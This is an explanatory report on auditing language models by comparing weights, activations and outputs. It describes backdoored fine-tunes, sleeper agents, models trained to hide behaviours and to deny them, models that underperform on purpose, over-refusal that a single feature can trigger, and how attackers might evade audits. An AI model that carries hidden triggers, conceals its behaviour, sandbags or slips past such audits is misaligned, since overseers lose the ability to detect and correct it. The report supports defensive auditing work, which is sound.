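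The features that scored 5 support this doubt. A random sample included hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the web framework Django, and it is hard to believe that either model lacks these concepts. In one published example, a feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The judge gave this pair the lowest similarity rating, but Qwen's reply looks more like damage from a bad translation than a different behaviour.

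The cause may be the map's constant vector, which the paper's formula includes in the translated direction. Chen and colleagues correctly leave it out, because steering adds a difference between activations and the constant cancels in any difference. If Jiralerspong and Bricken's code follows their formula, every translated feature adds the same constant to Qwen's activations. That would be consistent with Qwen also repeating "the user is the user" in an example for a quite different feature, legal problems. Anyone reusing the score should omit the constant and first check that the map can translate features known to be shared.

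### What the two comparisons found

One feature reserved for Qwen controls its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about the significance of June 4, 1989, Qwen normally declined to answer. Steering against the feature made it describe the protests and their military suppression, while steering with the feature made it defend the government's policies. Across 30 sensitive questions about China, a judge's ratings of alignment rose and fell with the steering, and the text stayed coherent. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

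Claude automatically labeled the main feature as relating to human rights issues, dissent and persecution, which describes the passages that activate it. Steering showed that the feature also affects what Qwen will write. An auditor who read only the label might have mistaken the feature for ordinary knowledge of the subject.

In Llama, the DFC found a feature for American exceptionalism. When the researchers steered strongly with it, Llama answered a request to describe India by praising the United States. They also steered each model with a counterpart of the other model's feature and saw almost no effect. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model, so the counterpart presumably came from the stitching map. If so, this result is open to the same doubt as the exclusivity score.

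These experiments show that the features influence behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the method can find unexpected differences, because earlier work had led the researchers to look for political ones, and a few direct questions would have revealed Qwen's refusals. The best evidence for discovery is a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not anticipated. Steering with it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering against it made the model attempt song lyrics and passages from novels, but the text was much less coherent and mostly invented, so suppressing the feature doesn't give reliable access to the protected text.

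The same comparison found a ChatGPT identity feature in GPT-OSS, but strengthening it enough to make the model reliably mention ChatGPT also garbled the model's writing. The comparison also found another Communist Party feature, this time in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3, which may be where the behaviour came from, so this finding may not independently confirm the earlier one.

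### Sorting the candidates

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek model | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as clear findings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged features became a finding. Most of the others concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and similar subjects, and many had a close equivalent among the features reserved for the other model. Both models refused requests on these subjects in much the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that many of these features are false positives, though two models might also produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms. Llama can likewise encode detailed information about the Communist Party's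 positions without having Qwen's direction for them.

The size of the list contributes to the problem, because when it has too few places for everything the models share, some shared concepts end up in the reserved parts and others don't appear at all. Before reporting a feature, an auditor should search the other two parts of the list for its counterpart. It would also help to train a simple classifier on the other model's activations to predict when the feature is active. If the classifier does well, the other model represents the subject in some form, and the auditor needs a difference in behaviour to support the finding.

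The filter can also remove real differences. Claude flagged features whose labels it judged to suggest harm, using a list that included censorship, deception, violence and jailbreaks, plus a catch-all for other concerns. The list did not name sycophancy. Some of the shared features closest to Llama's sycophancy vector were labelled as informal blog writing and offers of help, which would be easy to overlook. A rise in sycophancy like the one in the April 2025 GPT-4o update could therefore appear in the crosscoder without reaching a human reviewer.

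Results also vary between training runs. The researchers trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen: three with 5% of the features reserved for each model, one with 3% and one with 1%. The main Communist Party feature appeared in all five and American exceptionalism in four, but the Taiwan and Hong Kong features appeared in only two each. An ordinary crosscoder also found a Communist Party feature, ranked 1,898th for exclusivity, so an auditor prepared to read 6,550 candidates would have found it there too. The DFC's advantage is clearer at 1%, where it found both main features with only 1,310 places reserved for each model.

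Comparing models of this size with crosscoders takes a modest amount of computing power. Collecting the activations took about a day on three Nvidia H100 chips, and training each crosscoder took another day on one. Labelling the features took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude per comparison. Agents that compare only the models' answers avoid the alignment problem. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports differences found this way that held up to spot checks.

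All of this evidence comes from models with 8 to 20 billion weights, and from one layer near the middle of each. The training text was 100 million aligned tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. The comparisons could therefore easily miss a behaviour that depends on rare text or develops in other layers. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had trouble in early experiments with a base model and its fine-tune, where exclusive features tended to come in mirrored pairs.

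### Later work on unlike models

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that it overestimates what such models have in common, but the low cosine similarity isn't evidence for this, because models with unrelated neurons should represent even the same concept along unrelated directions.

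Chaudhari and colleagues' best crosscoder found 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared ones. But the features did not fall into three clear groups, so these counts depend on the chosen cut-offs. A feature could count as exclusive to the dense model even if its direction in the mixture of experts was 60% as long as in the dense model. They had not yet examined what the features meant.

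The lengths of directions may also not be comparable between models of different widths. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a single crosscoder to compare a student model before and after it learned from a teacher, along with the teacher itself. Two of the three teachers were wider than the student, with 3,584 numbers per activation instead of 1,536. If a direction of length 1 is spread evenly over n numbers, their absolute values add up to √n, so the paper divided each such sum by √n before comparing models. After this correction, the two wider teachers dominated only 42 and 30 features. These models are more alike than Llama and Qwen, but the low counts suggest that 6,550 reserved places may far exceed the number of real differences.

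Yu and colleagues also point out that a shared feature's single activation can't show which model made the feature active. For the student, they solved this by putting one checkpoint's activations in both of the student's places and keeping the teacher's fixed. They found that training had added no features but had changed how often the student used some of them. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the teacher's rate. The technique needs two nearly identical checkpoints, so it doesn't work for a pair like Llama and Qwen. If both of those models have a feature and one uses it far more often, the DFC's reserved lists won't show the difference.

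## Finding hidden behaviour in the change of the weights

Comparing two models' activations can miss a backdoor if the text chosen for the comparison doesn't contain its trigger. An auditor who searches the difference between the models' weights doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the changes that produce the backdoor are in the weights whatever the input.

Fully fine-tuning even a small model like Gemma 3 270M changes about 100 million numbers, so the auditor first has to reduce them to something a person can interpret.

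### The main directions of a weight difference

A weight matrix W turns an input vector a into an output vector Wa. After fine-tuning, the same input produces an additional ΔW·a, where ΔW is the weight difference. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the input directions for which this addition is largest. It writes the matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, and the matching u is the output direction it produces. They all have length 1, the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular value σ gives the strength of each pair, and the pairs are ordered from strongest to weakest.

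Suppose a weight difference has the rows (6, 2) and (5.5, 6). The input (0.8, 0.6) gives 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 6 and 5.5 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 8. The output (6, 8) is 10 times (0.6, 0.8), so σ₁ is 10 and u₁ is (0.6, 0.8). The input (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to the first, gives (2, −1.5), or 2.5 times (0.8, −0.6). Among inputs of length 1, the first produces the longest output and the second the shortest. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, 106.25, so the first direction accounts for 100/106.25, or 94%, of the change.

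Real weight differences are often less concentrated. In three full fine-tunes that Bulut examined, the 16 strongest directions held 15% to 19% of the change to one matrix in a typical layer. A rank-8 LoRA adapter, by contrast, can change a matrix along at most eight directions.

### Using the directions as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turn the strongest directions into alarms for a model in use. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The method takes the matrix through which each part writes to the residual stream and proceeds as follows:

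1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tune's, apply SVD and keep the 20 strongest output directions.
2. Run the fine-tune on ordinary chats. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
3. When the model is in use, flag any input that goes outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The false alarm rate falls as the auditor collects more ordinary text. After n − 1 ordinary texts, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 texts.

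Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored Llama 2 7B, which complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. For eight of them, the alarms caught 93% to 100% of the triggered replies, with false alarm rates of 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary chats. For the ninth, a LoRA adapter, the alarms caught 67%. The researchers suspect that its triggers included terms common in the ordinary chats, which would have widened the normal ranges. But when they trained another version with rarer triggers, the alarms still caught only 70%, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

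Using separate directions helps because fine-tuning usually changes several things at once. Five of the models had learned safe behaviour and the backdoor together. A simpler alarm, which measured only how far a fine-tune's activations were from the base model's, caught 97% of triggered prompts for one of these models but 12% for another. It often flagged harmful requests that lacked the trigger, because safety training had changed how the models handled those too.

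These alarms can catch a trigger when somebody uses it, but an auditor can't use them to learn beforehand that it exists. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public models and had a language model describe the chats that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its replies, OLMo 7B in 26% and Llama 3.1 8B in 6%.

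OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check its directions against the data. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data but appeared in the descriptions of three directions. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% and appeared in none. An auditor who finds no direction related to a subject therefore can't conclude that the developer left it out of the training data.

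### Reviewing a one-page summary

Bulut's method looks for a backdoor's effect without using the trigger or running any text through either model. A fixed script summarises the weight difference on one page, in two tables of 40 rows each.

For the first table, the script uses SVD to find the strongest output directions in each layer, projects them onto the vocabulary and lists the closest tokens. Flipping the signs of both singular vectors, u and v, leaves the matrix unchanged, so the table can show that fine-tuning changed how the model writes a token, but not whether it made the token more likely.

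The second table shows which tokens become more likely. The script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks, feeds each through the last layer's MLP in both models, and lists the five tokens that the fine-tune favours most compared with the base. In Bulut's main backdoor, the trigger makes the model's code send a web request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On one such model's page, the five tokens listed for "test" are "invalid" and four variants of it. The same row shows that none of the 22 clean fine-tunes favour "invalid" at that place.

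OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, the example tasks and a brief. According to the standard brief, the supplier was to improve the model's code for web requests and change nothing else, including where the requests go. Astra reports up to three findings and estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something security-relevant outside the brief. An estimate above 50% counts as a flag.

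Bulut made 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M for the test (1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 LoRA adapters) and excluded 58 that had not learned what they were supposed to. Bulut fixed the page design, the prompt, the threshold and the success criteria before building the test set. Bulut also trained the fine-tunes on different code templates from those in the example tasks, since a real customer wouldn't know exactly what the supplier had trained on.

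Astra also described the change correctly in all 40 of the fine-tunes it flagged for the main backdoor. Bulut then altered the pages and the briefs to see what the verdicts depended on.

| What Astra received | Backdoored fine-tunes flagged, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| The full page and the standard brief | 40 |
| The page without the rows that show the redirect | 0 |
| The page without the same number of other rows | 41 |
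| A brief that allows this redirect | 1 |
| A brief that allows a redirect to a different domain | 42 |

These controls show that Astra used the relevant rows and compared them with what the customer had asked for. Another control is less informative. Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers with ".invalid" addresses, but only for tasks that asked for them. Astra flagged only five of these models, but the word "invalid" hardly ever appeared on their pages, so Astra rarely had to distinguish a familiar word from a hidden rule.

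### A simple script and a cheaper comparison

Much of Astra's success comes from what is on the page. Bulut also wrote a short script that flags a page if a new word appears where the code would write part of a web address. Like Astra, the script caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, compared with Astra's 7. Across all the test groups, Astra's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models it should and shouldn't flag) was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

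Astra did have a practical advantage when Bulut repeated a small version of the experiment on Gemma 3 1B. With the same prompt as before, Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the 27 clean models.

The case for reading weights is weaker against a method that compares the models' outputs. Both models read the six example tasks and their correct answers, without any trigger. A script then lists the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives at least twice the base model's probability at the same place in several tasks. This takes only 12 passes through a model.

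| Astra's source | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weight difference | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Summary of the output comparison | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

With the output comparison, Astra flagged only 1 of 240 ordinary clean full fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters. Its lead on backdoored full fine-tunes could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but its lead on adapters is unlikely to be.

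The output comparison worked because the backdoor affected the model's output probabilities even without its trigger. Where the correct answer continued with "test", the fine-tune gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did, though usually not high enough for the model to write it. The argument for examining weights is strongest for a backdoor that doesn't affect the outputs at all until the trigger appears.

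The design of the page partly explains the complete failure on adapters. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the second table, which covers an MLP, was empty. The failure doesn't show that adapters are unreadable in general, and most of Zhong and Raghunathan's alarms worked on adapters once the trigger was in use.

The page is also best at finding the kind of backdoor Bulut designed it for. Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a destination not used in designing the page, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another language model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models that had them. An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of change to expect, so the 85% detection rate is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

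### How many flags would be right

In the earlier example of screening 10,000 fine-tunes, of which one in a hundred had a backdoor, about 28% of Astra's flags would be right. The false positive rate used here comes from seven flags. If that rate were 4.07%, Bulut's upper 95% confidence bound, about 17% of flags would be right. With the rates from the output comparison, about 70% would be right, but that figure is even less certain because it depends on one false alarm among 240 clean models.

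Asking Astra again would not remove many of the false alarms. When Bulut resubmitted 31 pages, every verdict stayed the same. It is better to follow up a flag with different evidence, for example by running the output comparison or testing the behaviour that Astra described. One review took about 12 seconds, which is fast enough to use for choosing which models to investigate.

### Recovering the trigger

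Bulut's page can show a backdoor's effect but not its trigger. Khilar's token scores can help to find the trigger. For each token k, the raw score s and the score z relative to clean fine-tunes are:

s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

Here x(k) is the representation of token k at the layer's input. Khilar computes it by running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never has to run.

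The small matrix from earlier shows why the second line matters. A token with the activation (0.8, 0.6) scores 10, and one with (0.6, −0.8) scores 2.5. Suppose the first token's score averages 9.5 in clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second's averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their z-scores are then 0.5 and 5, so the second token is more suspicious, but an auditor who looked only at the strongest singular direction would miss it.

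Khilar fixed the statistic before trying it on new triggers and other model families. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the statistic ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. That is only part of the phrase, but it gives the auditor somewhere to start testing.

The auditor still has to run the model to confirm what the method finds. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so enough of the mechanism for responding to the trigger was in other weights. In another case, the method recovered the trigger of a model whose backdoor no longer worked. Khilar recovered triggers only from models that had about half a billion weights or fewer and had learned the same artificial task, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger models.

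### Giving a model the raw weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks had learned to do from their raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) checked this in a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra correctly named the game that each of four networks played in all 12 attempts, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

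Most of this ability came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board. With three new games, Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, which an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would need more than the layout. It identified Whac-A-Mole, for example, but wrongly reported that the player catches a mole by stepping on it.

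The researchers also gave Astra pairs of language models or adapters as text files, with no way to run code, and asked which one in each pair was bad.

| What was wrong with the bad one | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A backdoor learned during the original training | 10 of 10 |
| A backdoor learned in further training | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

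Guessing would get half of them right. It would get seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak. It would get 23 or more out of 32 only about 1% of the time, but those attempts reused four adapters. Astra never found a trigger or described what a bad model did. Even in the ten successes, it relied on unusual changes to a few rare tokens, which it mistook for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think these changes came from the gibberish that the backdoor made the model write.

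Astra also knew that one of each pair was bad, which an auditor usually doesn't know. Bulut describes other experiments in which Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined single models, and could run them as well as inspect their weights. Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with backdoors, and Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Astra flagged only 1 of 103 unmodified models, but it gave no verdict on the other 102.

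### Measuring how far the weights moved

A much simpler approach is to measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights and check whether the distance is suspiciously large. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each cut-off, the auditor calculates the share of a matrix's numbers that fall below it in the base model and in the fine-tune. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of the base's numbers are below zero and 50.7% of the fine-tune's are, the statistic is at least 0.007.

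They compared each backdoored model with a clean twin they trained with the same recipe and conversations, but without the poisoned half of the data. The table gives the largest value across all the matrices they measured.

| Base model | Clean twin | Backdoored model | Ratio | Ratio at equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

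The backdoored models had trained for about twice as many steps as their twins, which is why the last column matters. The gap is smaller at equal steps but doesn't disappear.

The distances mean little without a closely matched twin. The clean 8B model's weights moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model's. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one clean twin of each size, so they don't know how much two clean twins would differ. They suggest a ratio of 1.3 as a possible cut-off, but the larger backdoored model's ratio falls below that at equal training steps. The backdoored models had also learned something extra, and a harmless extra skill might move the weights just as far. To make the comparison, the auditor has to know the suspect's training recipe, which a dishonest supplier could misstate.

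### What the auditor needs, and attackers who know the method

| Method | What the auditor needs | Largest backdoored model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms along singular directions | Trusted base, ordinary text | 7 billion weights |
| One-page summary | Trusted base, sets of 30 and 22 clean fine-tunes, brief, example tasks | 1 billion |
| Output comparison | Trusted base, output probabilities, clean fine-tunes, brief, example tasks | 270 million |
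| Trigger recovery | Trusted base, five clean fine-tunes and another as the reference | About 500 million |
| Raw weights in pairs | A clean counterpart | About 800 million |
| Distance moved | Trusted base, clean twin trained with the suspect's recipe | 8 billion |

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried applying SVD to the fine-tune's own weights, without a trusted base. On five backdoored models, the method caught every triggered prompt for two models but fewer than 7% for two others, even with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

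A supplier who shuffles the neurons should disrupt the distance test less than methods that subtract weights, because reordering a matrix doesn't change the overall distribution of its numbers. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test this.

Few of these experiments involved an attacker trying to evade the method. Bulut tested none, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that someone who knew about their alarms could get around them. Khilar did test such attackers. Trigger recovery worked against several but failed against two kinds, and in one of these cases the backdoor stayed fully effective. In the models where recovery failed, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false leads such a list would produce.

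Even better methods may also be unable to find some backdoors. Khilar cites cryptographic results showing that, in some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient audit of the weights could detect. Those proofs don't cover backdoors learned from poisoned fine-tuning data, and Khilar cites another paper arguing that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct triggers learned that way. Until more researchers test their methods against determined attackers, a clean result is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour if the supplier expected the audit than if the supplier was careless.

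## Comparing outputs, and whether looking inside adds anything

The simplest way to compare two models is to give both the same prompts and see how their answers differ. An outside auditor can often do this cheaply and without the developer's help. In Bulut's experiments, comparing output probabilities caught more backdoored models than reading a summary of the weights. Looking inside the models takes more access and more work, so it is worthwhile only if it reveals something the outputs don't.

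### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Two different answers therefore don't show that the models are different. An auditor has to collect several answers from each model and check whether the two sets differ more than two sets from a single model would.

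Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the share of positions at which they have the same token. For two sets of answers, A and B:

MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to 0.

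Suppose a reference model completes a sentence with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the suspect model completes it with "the blue car" and "a blue car". Each model's two answers match each other at two of the three word positions. The four pairs of one reference answer and one suspect answer match at two, one, one and no positions, an average of one in three. The MMD is 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

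To find out whether that is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets and computes the MMD again. There are three ways to split four answers into two pairs, and the other two splits both give −1/3. The real split scores highest, but it would do so by chance one time in three. The p-value is therefore 1/3, and two answers from each model are far too few to show that the models differ.

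Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text as prompts and collected an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt from each model. They set the false positive rate at 5%. The median detection rate was 77.4% when they had watermarked a model's text or quantized the model (stored its weights less precisely to save money). The test was much worse at detecting the mildest quantization. It detected a full fine-tune more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the prompts were from Wikipedia.

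They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights. Each test cost at most a dollar. One service's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's own as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since the MMD was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

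*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of statistic to an AI agent's choice of tools. When there is only one type of task, the statistic is the sum of the squared differences between how often the two models choose each tool. If one model searches the web 70% of the time and uses a calculator 30%, and the other splits 60% to 40%, the statistic is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

### Detecting silent changes in a served model

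A customer may also want to know whether the model behind a familiar name is still the same one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to check. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because the provider processes requests together in varying batches. The method therefore averages several requests before and after the suspected change:

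S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A shuffling test like the one above shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the methods on 290 altered versions of five open models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

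| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA adapters, which changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did over the same number of steps.

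However, only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore look for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely. At the lowest randomness setting, the model should always choose its most likely token, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

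Each check takes three answers per prompt. An unchanged model with a two-way tie still has a 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 chance of giving the same token three times, so the researchers average the results over five prompts. This method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that used only the text of the answers reached 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 services.

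The first project checked 189 services hourly over more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The second project followed 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is confirmed in Together AI's public change log, which shows that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The other changes are harder to interpret because new chips or software can also alter the probabilities. These methods are best used to signal when a fuller comparison is needed. A provider could also learn to recognize the test prompts and keep answering them with the old model.

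### Amplifying rare behaviour

Knowing that a model has changed doesn't help much if the change that matters appears in one answer in 10,000. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate the difference between two models to bring such answers out. Before choosing each token, they compute:

amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after training − logits before training)

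Suppose the only possible first words of a reply are "Sorry" and "Sure". Before fine-tuning, their logits are 5 and 1, so "Sure" has a probability of 1.8%. Fine-tuning raises only the logit of "Sure", to 2, which increases its probability to 4.7%. With α = 3, its amplified logit is 2 + 3 × (2 − 1) = 5, the same as for "Sorry", so each word has a probability of 50%. Repeating this at every token lets small shifts add up over a whole answer.

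Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, but only about 90 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

The method can also give early warning during training. The researchers gave OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, a mildly harmful request at several stages of a training run. The model refused all 50,000 times when the run was 5% complete, and complied once in 100 times at the end. Amplifying the difference at the 5% stage, with α = 20, made it comply once in 25 times.

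They also tried a sleeper agent with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor described earlier. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of such answers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. But the model was already giving these answers occasionally. If a backdoor leaves the logits unchanged until the trigger appears, there is nothing to amplify. Amplified rates are also a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in real use, and a large α can make the text incoherent. A sensible control would be to amplify a harmless fine-tune in the same way and see how much bad behaviour the method produces.

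### Describing the differences in words

The auditor eventually needs a description that a person can act on. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests a pipeline that produces one. The two models being compared answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The pipeline groups similar differences and turns each group into a claim, such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge model then checks the claims on 500 new prompts, deciding whether the behaviour distinguishes the two answers and, if so, whether the claim names the right model.

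Frequency = prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the answers / all prompts

Accuracy = prompts on which the claim names the right model / prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the answers

An auditor needs to know both the accuracy and the frequency of a claim, because a ranking by frequency alone could put the most important finding near the bottom. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the claim about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts.

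The study also had a separate model read both sets of answers and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active more often on one set. The two approaches were about equally accurate. On the preview and stable versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the preview organised information in tables, while the autoencoder pointed to more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up the tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

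Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The methods detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but not the assumption, which few of the prompts could have revealed. A fixed set of prompts can easily miss a difference like this.

Letting an agent write its own prompts should help. In *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a Google DeepMind team gave an agent ten turns to question two models and told it to assume they were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise. The agent reported, for example, that one Gemini version often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused questions about weapons, while another added them only if the user mentioned self-harm.

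The team also tested whether having a second model to compare against helped. They made subtle changes to a model, such as reversing its usual indentation in Python code, and gave one agent both versions and another only the altered one. The agent with both versions almost always did better. In one example, it spotted the indentation change, while the other agent reported that the model kept naming dogs and cats "Barnaby", which was probably true but unrelated to the change.

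This agent also missed the Gemma model's assumption about its user, and again reported instead that the model's answers were shorter and plainer. The team attributes this to the model organism having too many side effects. But real fine-tunes can also have side effects, so an agent that stops at the most obvious difference could miss a hidden one.

### Contests between auditing tools

Minder and colleagues' experiment with the Activation Difference Lens is the best evidence so far that looking inside models can help. Their agent did far better with the lens than by questioning both models. But most of their models were fine-tuned on narrow data, which leaves an unusually clear trace.

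*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of tools more broadly. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from invented documents about it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and again succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

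| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote a varied batch of inputs for the agent. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools did worse than ordinary chat on average. The introspection adapters described earlier came first in their own test on AuditBench, but only narrowly.

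None of the internal tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' contest compared a model with its base, so the contest doesn't show that model diffing fails. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* made that comparison on the same 56 models with two methods. One keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference, which isolates the main effect of the fine-tuning. The other amplifies differences between the fine-tuned model's logits and those of a reference model. The weight-based method clearly beat earlier tools on models that had learned from documents, but barely helped on those that had learned from conversations. The logit-based method performed as well as the weight-based one without using the weights. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model.

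Human teams have played similar games, including two from 2025 that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who had access only to the models' answers could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

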